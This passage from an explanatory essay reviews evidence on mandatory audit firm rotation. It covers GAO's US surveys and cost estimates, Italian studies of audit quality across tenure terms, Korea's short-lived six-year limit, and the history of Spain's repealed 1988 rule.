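The middle three percentages apply to a first-year fee that is already higher, so the total ranges from 1.43 times the usual cost (1.21 × 1.18) to 2.28 times (1.39 × 1.64). An audit that normally costs $1 million would therefore cost between $1.43 million and $2.28 million in the first year. Spread over a ten-year term, the extra would be $43,000 to $128,000 a year, and part of it would arise anyway because companies sometimes change auditors voluntarily. Audit fees averaged 0.04% of operating costs among the large companies GAO checked, so even the high estimate would be a small expense for such a company. GAO presented the range as an illustration, not a representative estimate.

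### Experience and self-interest

The Italian respondents had experienced a rotation rule, while the Americans were mostly predicting the effects of one. About 99% of the Fortune 1000 companies had no rotation policy, and they had kept their auditors for 22 years on average. But many had recently been forced to change auditors. About 20% had employed theirs for less than three years, largely because Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had collapsed in 2002. The Americans' views on the first year with a new auditor therefore deserve more weight than their views on how auditors behave under a fixed limit, which few had seen. The Italian auditors were also predicting when they said that more frequent rotation would help, since their rule allowed auditors to stay for nine years.

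The Italians may have been more favorable because they had experienced rotation and found it easier than companies had feared. But people also tend to defend the arrangements they know, and in both countries most managers preferred their own country's existing arrangement. The results of the two surveys fit either explanation.

The American audit firms had the most obvious interest in the result, since a limit would have ended client relationships that had brought in fees for decades. They also had reason to play down the pressure on their partners, because admitting it would cast doubt on past audits. Even so, 28% of the firms and 33% of the companies said that the pressure to keep a client was at least a moderate factor in how auditors handled serious problems. Only about 18% of each expected that to be true under rotation. So a substantial minority of a group largely opposed to the rule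 expected it to relieve the pressure somewhat. The Italian auditors' answer is harder to dismiss as self-serving, because it implied that they could be more independent than they were.

Finance chiefs had a different interest, because they would have to explain the company to a new auditor and might lose some influence over the old one. GAO asked about an alternative to rotation, a contract of several years that the company could not cancel. This would weaken the threat of dismissal, yet 61% of finance chiefs and 57% of audit committee chairs saw no benefit in it, compared with 30% of audit firms. Their objection may have been reasonable, since a company could not replace a poor auditor until the contract ended, but it is also consistent with wanting to keep control.

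Accounting Today's *The Hon. David M. Walker Comptroller General of the United States*, an open letter to the head of GAO, complained that the agency's procedures could have led only to the conclusions it reached. The complaint is fair for the surveys, which covered audit firms and the companies they audit but left out the investors who rely on audits. GAO did interview institutional investors, regulators and consumer advocates, and most of them also opposed mandatory rotation at that time. Their main concerns included the small number of capable audit firms, since the four largest firms audited companies that accounted for 99% of listed companies' sales.

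### Perceived independence and errors found

Opinions are direct evidence of perceived independence if they come from the people whose confidence matters. GAO asked companies what investors would think, and 65% expected individual investors to see auditors as more independent under rotation. *Auditor rotation and the appearance of independence* reports two experiments with non-professional investors, one involving a 26-year audit relationship. The investors saw no significant difference in independence between rotating the firm and rotating only the partner, but they expected more independence from an auditor overseen by a strong audit committee. Changing the whole firm may therefore do little more to reassure small investors than changing the partner.

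Opinions are much weaker evidence about errors. An auditor who has missed a problem usually does not know it, and a manager who has hidden one is unlikely to mention it in a questionnaire. The 79% who feared more failures after a change of auditor may be right, but their answers do not show how many errors a new auditor misses or how many it finds that the previous auditor missed.

GAO looked in the restatements of Fortune 1000 companies for direct evidence that new auditors find old mistakes. Among companies that changed auditor, 10.7% (three of 28) restated their accounts for 2001 because of error or fraud, compared with 2.5% of the others. For 2002, the rates were 3.9% (eight of 204) and 1.2%. The higher rates are consistent with new auditors finding old mistakes, but they are based on very few restatements. Many of the companies had also just left Arthur Andersen, whose former clients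 may have faced unusual scrutiny. For most of the restatements, public filings did not show whether management, a regulator or an auditor had found the problem, or whether it was found before or after the change of auditor.

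## Italy: early and late years under a long-standing rule

The managers and auditors in the Bocconi survey were judging a rule that Italy had adopted in 1975. Researchers can check their opinions against Italian accounts, fees and working hours, because these data come from auditors who faced a fixed departure date.

### From three short terms to one long one

Under Presidential Decree 136 of 1975, a listed company appointed its audit firm for three years and could renew the appointment twice, so no firm could stay for more than nine years in a row. *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* (Mara Cameran, Annalisa Prencipe and Marco Trombetta, 2016) reports that the rule applied only to the largest listed companies at first and reached the rest in the mid-1980s. Companies also had to keep the firm for each full three-year term, so Italy combined required retention with required rotation,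 one of the regimes Dopuch and colleagues tested in the laboratory.

Most companies renewed both times. Legislative Decree 303 of 2006 then abolished the renewals, so a company now appoints its audit firm once, for nine years. *Short Horizon for Audit Partner and Audit Quality* (2026) reports that Italy combines this limit for firms with a seven-year limit for partners. The European Union's later rules allow member states to set limits below ten years, so Italy did not have to change its own.

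Italian law also bars audit firms from selling most other services to their listed clients, so consulting income, which was decisive for the large firm in the earlier example, matters less. Lawsuits are also a weaker threat. Italy scores 6.22 on an index of auditors' litigation risk, the same as France and Germany, while the United States scores 15. American auditors therefore have more reason to resist a client they want to keep, so the Italian results probably apply better to continental Europe than to the United States.

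### No companies outside the rule

Every Italian listed company had to rotate auditors, so researchers cannot compare them with similar companies that were free to keep theirs. Instead, they compare the early years of an auditor's engagement with the late years. This can show how audits change during an engagement, but not whether the rule improves audits overall.

As a hypothetical example, Italian auditors might score an average of 70 out of 100 in their first three years, 75 in the next three and 80 in the last three, which gives an overall average of 75 under the rule. If auditors with no limit would settle at 82 once they knew their clients, the rule lowers average quality by seven points. If they would instead grow complacent and settle at 68, the rule raises it by seven. Researchers comparing early with late years would find the same ten-point rise in both cases.

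Other companies are poor substitutes for the missing comparison group. Unlisted Italian companies have no outside shareholders watching a share price, and foreign listed companies are subject to different courts and regulators.

The Italian data avoid one weakness of studies of voluntary auditor changes. An Italian company that reached the nine-year limit had to change auditor whether or not anything was wrong, and it knew the date years ahead.

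### A cheap first year

*Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?* (Cameran, Francis, Marra and Pettinicchio, 2015) used Italian data on audit fees and the hours auditors worked. According to Zanella's Bocconi University article, *The Dark Side of the Audit Firm Rotation Rule*, the study looked for three possible harms. A departing auditor might stop trying, clients might pay more, and a new auditor might do worse work until it had learned about the client.

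The researchers found no sign that departing auditors cut their effort or that quality fell in the final year. But fees in that year were 7% above normal. The researchers thought this might be opportunistic, since an auditor that must leave anyway cannot lose the client by overcharging. New auditors charged 16% less than normal in their first year while working 17% more hours. Their above-normal fees in later years more than made up for the discount.

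For an audit that normally costs the client 100 and takes 100 hours, the departing auditor charges 107 in its last year. Its successor charges 84 in its first year and works 117 hours, so it earns about 0.72 per hour (84/117), or 28% less than usual. If each hour of work costs the successor 1, it makes 33 less than in a normal year, because it charges 16 less and spends 17 more on work.

The firm can recover this without a dramatic price rise. Its final year brings in an extra 7. To recover the rest of the client's discount, it needs another 9 over the seven years in between, which means charging about 1.3% above the normal fee in each of those years. To recover the whole 33, it needs another 26, or about 3.7% above the normal fee each year. If the premium in those seven years were 3% (an invented figure), the client would pay 84 + 721 + 107 = 912 over nine years, only 1.3% more than the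 900 it would pay at the normal price. A company that looked only at the first year would think rotation had saved it money.

This may explain why most people interviewed in the Bocconi survey thought that rotation had lowered the costs of switching auditors or left them unchanged. They were right about the opening price but may have overlooked what came later. GAO's American respondents had expected a new auditor's first-year work to cost 21% to 39% more than usual, and the 17% increase in hours in Italy is slightly below that range. Neither the fees nor the hours include the time a client's staff spend explaining the company to the new auditor, which was a large part of GAO's estimate.

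As DeAngelo's account predicts, the discount was followed by higher fees. The extra hours are also relevant to Simunic and Stein's objection that nobody had shown auditing to have a significant learning curve. Some of those hours may have gone into closer scrutiny, but new auditors who worked 17% more hours for 16% less money probably had a lot to learn about the client.

Cameran and colleagues also found that the quality of audited earnings was lower in the first three years after rotation than in later years. They concluded that the Italian evidence does not support mandatory rotation, because it costs money and the accounts improve the longer an auditor stays. They warned more strongly about larger economies. According to Zanella, they said the rule had not disrupted the Italian market but might change how accounting firms organize themselves in the United States.

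When companies change auditors every nine years, a third of all audits fall in a new auditor's weak first three years. If companies would otherwise keep their auditors for 20 years, the share would be 15%, so the rule would lead to about 18 more weak audits in every 100. This calculation assumes that audits stay good from the tenth year to the twentieth, which Italian data can't confirm because the rule ends every engagement at nine years.

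### More cautious accounts in the last term

Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta also found that audits improve with tenure, but they drew almost the opposite conclusion. They compared the three terms at 171 non-financial listed companies between 1985 and 2004, using 1,184 company-years (one company's accounts for one year). They excluded companies that used smaller audit firms or had changed auditor voluntarily. They stopped in 2004 because new international accounting standards would have made later accounts hard to compare with earlier ones.

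Italy had too few listed companies in each industry to estimate normal accruals in the usual way, so the researchers compared each company with its own previous year. They looked at working capital, which here means mainly unpaid customer bills and unsold stock, less what the company owes its suppliers. If W is working capital and S is sales, the abnormal part in year t is

W(t) − [W(t−1)/S(t−1)] × S(t),

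which they then divided by the year's sales. For example, a company with sales of €100 million and working capital of €20 million grows to sales of €110 million. Its working capital should grow to €22 million. If the accounts show €24 million, the abnormal part is €2 million, or 1.8% of sales. It may mean that the company has recorded sales too early or valued its stock too generously. It may also mean that customers are paying more slowly.

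The researchers treated lower values as a sign of more cautious accounts and therefore of better audits. They added two tests based on share prices. One measured how fully reported profits reflect bad news that has already lowered the share price. The other measured how strongly share prices respond to reported profits, since they should respond more strongly when investors trust the audit. The table gives the results by term, with the last two rows calculated from the published coefficients.

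| Measure | Years 1–3 | Years 4–6 | Years 7–9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average abnormal working capital, as a share of sales | 1.1% | 0.3% | −0.5% |
| Difference from years 1–3 after controls, as a share of sales | – | −0.4 points | −1.2 points |
| Reduction in profit when shares fall 20 points behind the market, as a share of the share price | 0.7% | 1.6% | 4.3% |
| Response of share prices to profits (higher means more trust) | 1.18 | 1.02 | 2.76 |

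The second row comes from a statistical model that compares each company with itself over time and allows for its growth, debt, profits and recent listing. The median company had sales of €172 million, so a difference of 1.2% of sales is about €2 million of reported profit. On the second, third and fourth measures, the last term differed significantly from the first, but the middle term did not.

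*Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* attributes the improvement to the end of reappointment pressure and to the auditor's knowledge that a competitor would soon review its work.

Greater caution may not mean better auditing. After controls, the shift was larger in company-years whose abnormal working capital already lowered profit (1.7% of sales) than in those where it raised profit (0.9%). This suggests that already cautious accounts became more so, and is weaker evidence that auditors stopped companies from inflating their profits. In the uncontrolled averages, however, the whole decline was among companies whose abnormal working capital raised profit.

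New listings are another complication. Companies tend to make their profits look better around the time they first sell shares to the public. Half of the observations came from companies that had been listed for six years or less, so some of the early years with an auditor were probably also early years on the stock exchange. The researchers controlled for the year of listing and the time since, but this may not remove the whole effect.

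### Two explanations for the same rise

Cameran thus worked on two studies of Italy, one treating the improvement over time as an argument against rotation and the other as a benefit of it. Both interpretations fit a rise from early to late years. This is easiest to see if we again treat audit quality as d × r, the probability of finding a problem times the probability of reporting it.

If learning alone explains the results, d averages 0.70 in the first three years and 0.80 afterwards, as in the earlier worked example, while r stays at 0.80. If reappointment pressure alone explains them, d is 0.80 throughout, and r is 0.70 until the last term, when it rises to 0.80.

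| Explanation | Years 1–3 | Years 4–6 | Years 7–9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Reappointment pressure | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.64 |

Audit quality rises from 0.56 to 0.64 in both rows. Comparing the first three years with all later ones shows a rise under either explanation (from 0.56 to 0.64 with learning, or to an average of 0.60 with pressure). Comparing the last term with the two before it also shows a rise under both.

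The two explanations predict different results for the middle term. If auditors learn a client in about three years, most of the improvement should come between the first term and the second. If pressure to win renewal lowers quality, more of the improvement should come in the third. The difference is less clear in practice than in the table, because pressure should also ease a little after the first renewal. An auditor seeking its first renewal has up to six more years of fees to protect, while one seeking its second has only three.

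On this test, the accounting measures point somewhat towards pressure. After controls, two-thirds of the fall in abnormal working capital came between the second term and the third, and the response of share prices did not improve until the third. But the estimates for the second term are too imprecise to settle the question. The data also fit a steady decline of about 0.1% of sales for each year of tenure, which slow learning could produce.

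Disciplinary records suggest the opposite. Consob, the Italian stock market regulator, suspends audit partners whom it suspects of misapplying auditing standards. Of its suspensions between 1992 and 2004, 58% concerned auditors in their first three-year term with a client, and the rate fell in each later term. By comparison, 39% of the company-years in the accounting study were first-term years. The comparison is rough because that study left out companies that changed auditor early. Still, the fall straight after the first term looks more like learning, and a suspension is more direct evidence of bad auditing than an accrual is.

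Other data could separate the two explanations better:

- **Results for each single year.** Under the old rule, an auditor most needed the client's goodwill in years three and six, just before a renewal. Pressure predicts weaker audits in those years and a recovery straight afterwards, while learning predicts a smooth rise.
- **Auditors' own lists of errors.** Audit firms keep records of the errors they find and of which ones the client corrected. If long-serving auditors find more errors, they have learned. If they find the same number but get more of them corrected, they have become firmer. Errors that only the next firm discovers would show what the old one missed.
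- **Audits before and after 2006.** Once the renewals were gone, pressure could no longer explain weak audits in the early years. If those years stayed weak, learning is the likelier cause. Researchers would need to compare Italy with another country that adopted the international accounting standards at the same time, or they might mistake the effect of the new standards for that of the new term.

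### Studies that find better accounts after a change

Another group of Italian researchers found that accounts improve when a new audit firm arrives. Corbella, Florio and colleagues (2012) pointed out in *Mandatory Auditor Rotation, Audit Fees and Audit Quality* that earlier studies had ignored fees. A new auditor that charges less may also do less, so a study that ignores fees can mistake the effect of a cheap audit for the effect of a new auditor. With fees held constant, they found an improvement on two measures of earnings management. An earlier version, *Mandatory auditor rotation, audit fees and audit quality* (Corbella and Florio, 2011), had found an improvement in abnormal working capital. Total payments to the auditor did not change after rotation, but a larger share went to audit work.

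A study that holds fees constant does not measure the full effect of rotation, which is what lawmakers need to know. If rotation causes the discount, any harm from the discount is part of that effect. Suppose a new auditor raises quality by three points at an unchanged fee, but the lower fee it accepts reduces quality by four. The rule makes audits one point worse, but a study that controls for fees would report a gain of three. This is unlikely to explain the 2012 result, because total fees in that sample did not fall, but it matters for anyone who wants to combine that result with the 16% discount found by Cameran and colleagues.

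The published finding was narrower. *Audit firm rotation, audit fees and audit quality* (Corbella, Florio and colleagues, 2015) used 1,583 company-years from 1998 to 2011 and found better accounts after rotation only at companies whose auditor was outside the Big 4, the four largest international audit networks. Total fees fell after rotation at Big 4 clients, consistent with the discount, and did not change at other companies.

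The improvement appeared only among clients of smaller audit firms, which removes much of the conflict with Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta, who had excluded those clients. It also fits DeAngelo's argument that smaller firms are less independent, because a forced change is then more likely to replace a compliant auditor. But the large firms audited more than 90% of Italian listed companies in the mid-2000s. If their share in this sample was similar, the improvement comes from fewer than 160 company-years and is weak evidence about the typical listed company.

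A second reason the results differ is what happens in a new auditor's first year. The improvement in the 2012 paper came mainly from accruals that reduced profit. A new firm may write down doubtful stock and unpaid bills because it does not know the client yet or wants its predecessor to take the blame. This lowers profit once and makes that year's accounts look more cautious. The write-downs could also correct real errors from earlier years. Researchers cannot tell the two apart from accruals, and studies that weight the first year differently can reach opposite conclusions.

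The studies also cover different periods. The accounting study of the three terms ended in 2004, when every first-term auditor could still seek renewal. The sample from 1998 to 2011 includes five years after Italy had abolished renewals. If pressure to win renewal had been making new auditors' work worse, their early years should have improved after 2006, and a sample that mixes the two regimes would make rotation look better than one drawn only from the old regime. The 1998 to 2011 sample also spans the change of accounting standards and the financial crisis, either of which could have affected accruals regardless of what auditors did.

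Two of the Italian researchers, Cameran and Pettinicchio (2026), have since reviewed the wider literature in *Auditor rotation*. They conclude that the most recent studies suggest mandatory rotation of the whole audit firm has limited or negative effects on audit quality, and they see partner rotation as the more balanced option.

### What a single long term would change

The two explanations lead to different advice about the term Italy adopted in 2006. If pressure causes the weak early years, a single non-renewable term should prevent them. In the example above, quality would be 0.64 from the start, compared with an average of 0.59 over three renewable terms. *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* cautiously supports this view, describing the 2006 change as a move in the right direction and recommending more research.

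If learning is the cause, abolishing the renewals changes little. The first three years are as weak as before, and average quality over nine years stays at 0.61. Even a 15-year term would raise the average only to 0.62. A guaranteed nine-year term also gives an auditor more reason to put effort into getting to know the client, but this gain was probably small because most Italian companies had renewed both times anyway.

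A single term relieves the pressure only if the client cannot end it early. Van Elten's experiment gives some support for protecting auditors from early dismissal. The drawback, as with the fixed contracts GAO asked about, is that a company would be stuck with a poor auditor, for nine years in Italy's case.

No company in the Italian studies kept its auditor for more than nine years. Familiarity may take longer than that to do serious harm, or the harm may never outweigh the benefit of what the auditor has learned. These studies don't show which.

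## South Korea and Spain: what two repealed rules can show

Italy's rule has covered every listed company for so long that nobody can compare the same companies with and without it. South Korea's rule lasted only from 2006 to 2010, so researchers can compare a company's accounts before and after a forced change. Korean companies also disclosed their auditors' hours and fees. Spain passed a nine-year limit in 1988 and abolished it in 1995, before any company had to change its auditor. Opponents of rotation have still cited Spain as a country that tried the policy and dropped it because it failed.

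### Korea's six-year limit

Before 1982, the Korean securities regulator assigned an auditor to every listed company. Companies then gained the right to choose their own. Choi, Lim and Mali (2017) write in *Mandatory audit firm rotation and Big4 effect on audit quality* that this shifted bargaining power to the companies and made it harder to protect auditors' independence. In 1997, the regulator required companies to keep each audit firm for at least three years and to change the audit partner every five years, which it later shortened to three years.

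These measures did not end the scandals. In 2003, SK Global, a large conglomerate, was found to have overstated its earnings by 1.5 trillion won. The regulator announced that about one in three Korean companies was committing accounting fraud. That December, it adopted mandatory firm rotation with a six-year tenure limit, to take effect in 2006.

The rule exempted companies with a foreign listing and, in 2010, companies that adopted international accounting standards early. It did not yet affect companies that had recently changed audit firms by choice, because they had not reached the limit.

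The regulator abolished the rule in 2010. Choi and colleagues say it did so because Korea was adopting international accounting standards and because businesses objected to the cost of "double regulation", as they had to rotate both partners and firms. Neither reason is evidence that audits had become worse, and the studies described here appeared years after the repeal.

South Korea's rule ended few very long relationships. Choi and colleagues identified 334 non-financial companies that had to change audit firms between 2006 and 2009. More than half had kept their auditor for eight years or less, and only 22 (7%) for 20 years or more. The large American companies in GAO's survey had kept theirs for 22 years on average. If familiarity between auditor and client takes decades to do serious harm, the rule could have removed little of that harm.

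The changes also moved business towards the largest audit firms. The Big 4 audited 178 of the 334 companies (53%) before the forced change and 230 (69%) afterwards.

### Accruals, fees and hours

*The Effect of Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation on Audit Quality* (Kwon, Lim and Simnett, 2014) compared audits after a forced change of firm with audits before 2006 by firms that had served the client for a long time, and with audits under the new rule at companies that had changed firm voluntarily. Abnormal discretionary accruals after a forced change did not differ significantly from those in either group.

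The comparison with long-serving auditors is more useful to a lawmaker. It compares a new auditor with one that already knows the client, so it includes both the drawback of having to learn about the client and any gain in independence. The result could mean that these two effects cancelled out, that both were small, or that accruals are too crude a measure to detect them. The comparison with voluntary changes mainly shows whether a forced change differs from a chosen one, because both auditors are new and have to learn about the client.

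Fees after a forced change were significantly higher than before the rule, but lower than the fees of auditors who stayed with their clients in the same years. Whether rotation seems to have raised or lowered fees therefore depends on the comparison. In an invented example, the average fee was 100 before 2006, and after 2006 it was 120 for continuing auditors and 112 for auditors who arrived through a forced change. The newcomers charged 12% more than the earlier average but about 7% less than continuing auditors, which is the same kind of discount as the 16% one in Italy. If the rule caused the general rise from 100 to 120, it made audits more expensive for everyone, but if something else caused the rise, the rule's visible effect was the discount.

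Audit fees and hours both increased even at companies that had not had to change auditor. Kwon and colleagues take this as a sign that the rule had effects well beyond the forced changes. There is some theoretical support for this, since a tenure limit gives auditors less time to recover their start-up costs and exposes their work to a competitor. But another nationwide change in those years could also have raised fees and hours for all clients.

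Companies outside the rule would help separate these explanations, but Choi and colleagues found only 12 with foreign listings. The repeal is little help either. If the rule caused the increase, fees and hours should have fallen after 2010, but the move to new accounting standards probably pushed them up at the same time.

*Conservative Reporting and Incremental Effect of Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation Policy* cites Kwon and colleagues as evidence that the Korean rule decreased audit quality, as measured by abnormal accruals. But Kwon and colleagues found no significant change, as Choi and colleagues correctly report. The error makes the Korean studies of accruals seem to agree more than they do.

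### Where the Korean studies disagree

Choi and colleagues found worse accounts after forced changes. They compared the 334 companies' accounts after the change with their accounts from the six years before it, and with those of companies that had changed audit firms voluntarily. They used two versions of the model that predicts normal accruals, and controlled for size, cash flow, debt, growth and losses.

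After a forced change of auditor, the absolute size of abnormal accruals rose by 3.1% of assets under one version of the model and 2.8% under the other. It was also higher than at companies that had changed auditors voluntarily, by 1.9% and 2.6% of assets. At a company with assets of 100 billion won, a difference of 3% is another 3 billion won of profit or loss unexplained by the model.

Measuring abnormal accruals by their absolute size treats an unexplained loss the same as an unexplained gain. Suppose a new auditor insists on writing off unsaleable stock, and a company's abnormal accruals move from −1% to −4% of assets. The measure worsens by three percentage points, although the auditor may have been right. When Choi and colleagues kept the sign, neither version showed a significant change from the years before, which agrees with Kwon and colleagues. But write-downs are unlikely to explain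 everything, because one version showed a small but significant increase when Choi and colleagues looked only at profit-raising accruals.

The increase in absolute accruals also depended on which earlier years Choi and colleagues used for comparison. It was clear against the old auditor's last three years but mostly disappeared against the three years before those. This would fit the evidence from Italy, where auditors also knew that they had to leave and were more cautious in their final terms. But when Choi and colleagues tested directly whether the old auditor's last three years were unusual, they generally found no significant difference.

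The study also mainly covers the early years of each new relationship. A company that had to change auditors in 2006 could contribute four years with its new auditor, while a company that had to change in 2009 could contribute only one. With complete data, 74% of these years would have been a new auditor's first or second, and none would have come after its fourth. In the earlier worked example, where an auditor needs three years to learn about a client, the average shortfall in detection is about 17% over the first two years but only 6% over a full six-year term. The Korean results may therefore overstate the harm from a rule that stays in force.

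*Conservative Reporting and Incremental Effect of Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation Policy* also finds that reporting got worse, using a different measure. Companies recognized bad news less promptly after a forced change of audit firm than they had under partner rotation alone, and less promptly than companies that had changed firm voluntarily. Companies whose auditor had served for more than eight years reported more conservatively than those whose auditor had served for less time. Like Choi and colleagues, the study found better results when a company moved from a smaller audit firm to one of the Big 4. Choi and colleagues estimated that such a move offset about three-quarters of the increase in absolute accruals, though this result was only weakly significant. Companies still chose their new auditor under the rule, and those that moved to a larger firm may already have been trying to improve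 their accounts, so the new auditor may not be the only cause of the better results.

A Korean study with the same main title as the Italian one, *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, reaches the opposite conclusion. It compared the first audits after forced and voluntary changes of auditor. Among financially distressed companies, auditors who arrived through a forced change were more likely to issue a first going-concern opinion. Their clients also had lower discretionary accruals.

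| Study | Measure | Compared with earlier audits | Compared with voluntary changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwon and colleagues | Discretionary accruals | No significant change | No significant difference |
| Choi and colleagues | Absolute size of abnormal accruals | Worse | Worse |
| *Conservative Reporting and Incremental Effect of Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation Policy* | Accounting conservatism | Worse | Worse |
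| *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* (Korea) | Going-concern opinions and discretionary accruals | – | Better |

The sharpest conflict is in the last column, where studies of the same rule reach three different answers. One likely cause is that companies counted as "voluntary" changed auditor for very different reasons. Some companies change after a dispute, or because they hope for a more lenient opinion. If many of the distressed companies that changed by choice were seeking leniency, their new auditors would issue few warnings, and auditors appointed through a forced change would look strict by comparison. Other companies may have changed early because they had known since December 2003 that the limit was coming. They had time to choose a suitable firm, which would make forced changes look bad by comparison.

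The period each study covered may also matter. The going-concern study used only the first year, when a new auditor is most likely to question what its predecessor accepted, while Choi and colleagues also included later years.

The additional warnings could be wrong, because a new auditor may not yet know how the company has survived earlier bad years. Researchers could check how many of the companies that received a warning failed soon afterwards. If 15 out of 20 failed, the auditors were probably perceptive, but if only two did, they were probably just cautious.

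Even if the warnings were right, the study would show only that a forced change can work better than a voluntary one. A lawmaker needs to know whether a forced change is better than no change, and none of the three studies that compared audits with earlier ones found an improvement. There is therefore no good evidence that Korea's rule improved audits, and some evidence that audits were worse in the first years after a change.

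### What else changed in Korea

These studies examined the same rule over largely the same years, so an unrelated event, most obviously the global financial crisis, could have affected all of them. Of the 334 forced changes that Choi and colleagues identified, 205 (61%) took place in 2008 or 2009. In a crisis, sales fall and customers pay late, which can enlarge abnormal accruals regardless of who audits the company. Choi and colleagues adjusted for differences between years, but this assumes that each year affected all companies about equally. Comparing companies within the same years avoids part of this problem, but again raises the question of which companies changed auditors voluntarily.

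Korean companies already had to change their audit partner every three years, so the studies measure what firm rotation added to a strict partner rule. A forced change of firm might bring a larger gain in a country where the same partner could stay for 15 years. Korean auditors also had some protection from dismissal before firm rotation began, because companies had to keep an auditor for at least three years.

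### Spain's rule before the first forced change

Spain joined the European Community in 1986, and its Audit Law of 1988 made audits compulsory for medium-sized and large companies. The law required a company to appoint an audit firm for three to nine years and then replace it. The old firm could return after three years. Carrera and colleagues reconstructed the rule's history from parliamentary records, the financial press and documents from auditors' associations. The conservative opposition had wanted a three-year limit, and the president of Spain's leading auditors' association had supported it.

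The rule could have forced changes well before 1997. Many companies had never had an audit before and had cautiously signed for the minimum of three years. Under a strict reading of the law, they had to find a new firm when those contracts ended. Auditors asked the regulator whether they could extend the contracts instead. In January 1991, it allowed extensions up to a total of nine years, and confirmed this in 1993. An engagement that began in 1988 could therefore last until 1997, and any company that changed firm before then did so by choice.

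Small audit firms had a lot to lose from mandatory rotation. In 1995, 42% of Spain's audit firms and self-employed auditors had only one client, and 76% had fewer than five. In a survey published in 1993, 59% of Spanish auditors opposed mandatory rotation, compared with 80% of British auditors, who had no such rule.

Spain's Socialist government lost its majority in 1993 and came to rely on the Catalan coalition Convergència i Unió, which had opposed rotation from the start. When a bill on limited liability companies reached the Senate, the coalition proposed an amendment to repeal the limit on auditors' tenure. The newspaper *Expansión* reported that the Socialists would accept it to win the coalition's support for a law on employee-owned companies. Carrera and colleagues present this bargain as likely but not proven.

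No party opposed the repeal, but the president of the audit regulator publicly disagreed with it. Carrera and colleagues found no reference to Spain's own experience of auditing in the repeal process. Parliament removed the limit soon after several financial scandals, including one at the bank Banesto. The regulator had fined Price Waterhouse the equivalent of about €763,000, or 3% of its annual fee income, for inadequate work at Banesto.

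### How Spain became a failed trial

After Enron's collapse, opponents of rotation cited Spain's experience as evidence. In March 2002, the head of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants told a US House committee that Greece and Spain had dropped rotation "after determining that the concept did not achieve public policy goals". The audit firm PricewaterhouseCoopers pointed to Spain's repeal and called rotation a bad idea. In 2004, the European accountancy federation also cited Spain in a report that rejected rotation.

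A British government review went further in 2003, stating that rotation in Spain had reduced the incentive to improve audits and had increased the number of first-time audits. Spain did have many first-time audits in those years, mainly because the law had just made audits compulsory. No rotation rule had yet forced a company to change its auditor. Carrera and colleagues name England's institute of chartered accountants among the bodies that mistook the simulations by Arruñada and Paz-Ares for evidence from Spain.

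GAO's otherwise careful 2003 report also described Spain as having had a rotation requirement from 1989 to 1995. Its source, a director of Spain's stock market regulator, said that Spain had removed the rule because competition among audit firms had increased and because companies had to bear the cost of training new auditors. GAO did not mention that the rule was repealed before it had imposed that cost on any company. The director's reasons could still be correct, since competition could have grown through voluntary changes of auditor and companies could foresee the cost of training.

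While others were citing Spain's repeal of the rule, Spain was considering firm rotation again. In May 2002, the government proposed that an audit firm could audit a listed company for no more than 12 years. The auditors' associations objected, and the government reached a compromise with Convergència i Unió. The final law let companies keep their audit firm, but required listed companies, companies under public supervision and those with a turnover above €30 million to change the partner and audit team every seven years. Carrera and colleagues found no discussion in these debates, either, of what had happened to the 1988 rule.

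### What Spanish audit opinions can test

Spain's experience can still help show whether auditors behave differently when they expect to leave. *Does mandatory audit firms rotation enhance auditor independence?* (Ruiz-Barbadillo, Gómez-Aguilar and Carrera, 2009) used Spain to examine how rotation affects independence. Since the rule had forced nobody out, going-concern opinions from those years can test only the effect of expecting a limit on tenure.

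Under the rule, a Spanish audit firm deciding in 1994 whether to issue a going-concern opinion on a troubled client had two more years of fees to protect if it had started in 1988, and five if it had started in 1991. After the repeal, either firm might hope to stay for another 20 years. If pressure to be reappointed affects auditors' judgment, they should have issued these opinions to troubled clients more often before 1995 than afterwards, especially where they had served the client longest.

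Finding no such difference would be only weak evidence against rotation, because Spain abolished its limit before any auditor reached its last permitted year, when the pressure should be weakest. Some auditors may also have expected the repeal, in which case the rule had little influence on them even while it was law.

A fall in warnings after 1995 would also be hard to interpret, because the same reform let companies reappoint their auditor one year at a time once the initial contract had ended. This gave companies more frequent chances to drop an auditor they disliked, which alone might have made auditors more compliant. No successor ever took over under the rule, so the Spanish data cannot show what a new auditor would have missed or discovered.

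*Audit firm tenure and independence*, by Garcia-Blandón and Argilés-Bosch, examined how audit opinions varied with tenure at Spanish listed companies from 2002 to 2009, when partners had to rotate but audit firms could stay indefinitely. Most earlier studies had considered only going-concern opinions at companies in financial trouble. This one also included other qualifications, in which an auditor states that something in the accounts is wrong or could not be checked. For example, an auditor might report that it believes a company has overvalued a property by €5 million if the company refuses to correct the figure.

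Auditors with longer tenure issued fewer qualifications unrelated to going concern, but tenure had no effect on going-concern opinions. Garcia-Blandón and Argilés-Bosch conclude that long-serving auditors give up some independence where it is relatively safe to do so. An auditor may face lawsuits and a damaged reputation if a company fails without a warning, while an overvalued property at a healthy company may never attract attention.

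Fewer qualifications could also mean that long-serving auditors are better at persuading clients to make corrections, since an auditor qualifies its report only when the client has refused to make one. The researchers tried to rule this out by including measures of accounting quality, and the result did not change. But such measures often fail to detect bad audits, so they may also have missed real improvements in the accounts.

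Companies may also have dismissed auditors who qualified their reports, leaving more lenient auditors with the longest tenures. Garcia-Blandón and Argilés-Bosch cite research by Krishnan which found that companies were more likely to change auditor after any qualification, and almost twice as likely after a going-concern opinion as after other qualifications. If dismissals explained the Spanish result, long-serving auditors should also have issued fewer going-concern opinions. They did not, so dismissals are a less convincing explanation, unless there were too few going-concern opinions to show a difference.

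The study therefore gives rotation more support than most of the Korean evidence does. It suggests that partner rotation does not remove all the effects of a long relationship with the same firm. But it does not show that a forced change of firm would produce better audits, because a new auditor might be more willing to qualify its report but less able to find the overvalued property. *Implementing mandatory audit firm rotation* describes a less favorable study of Spain by Gómez-Aguilar and colleagues (2018), covering 1998 to 2010. They argued that firm rotation would probably raise fees and lose auditors' knowledge of their clients without necessarily improving quality. Their data also came from companies that had changed firm voluntarily, so they were predicting the effects of forced rotation.

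### Decisions in the United States and South Africa

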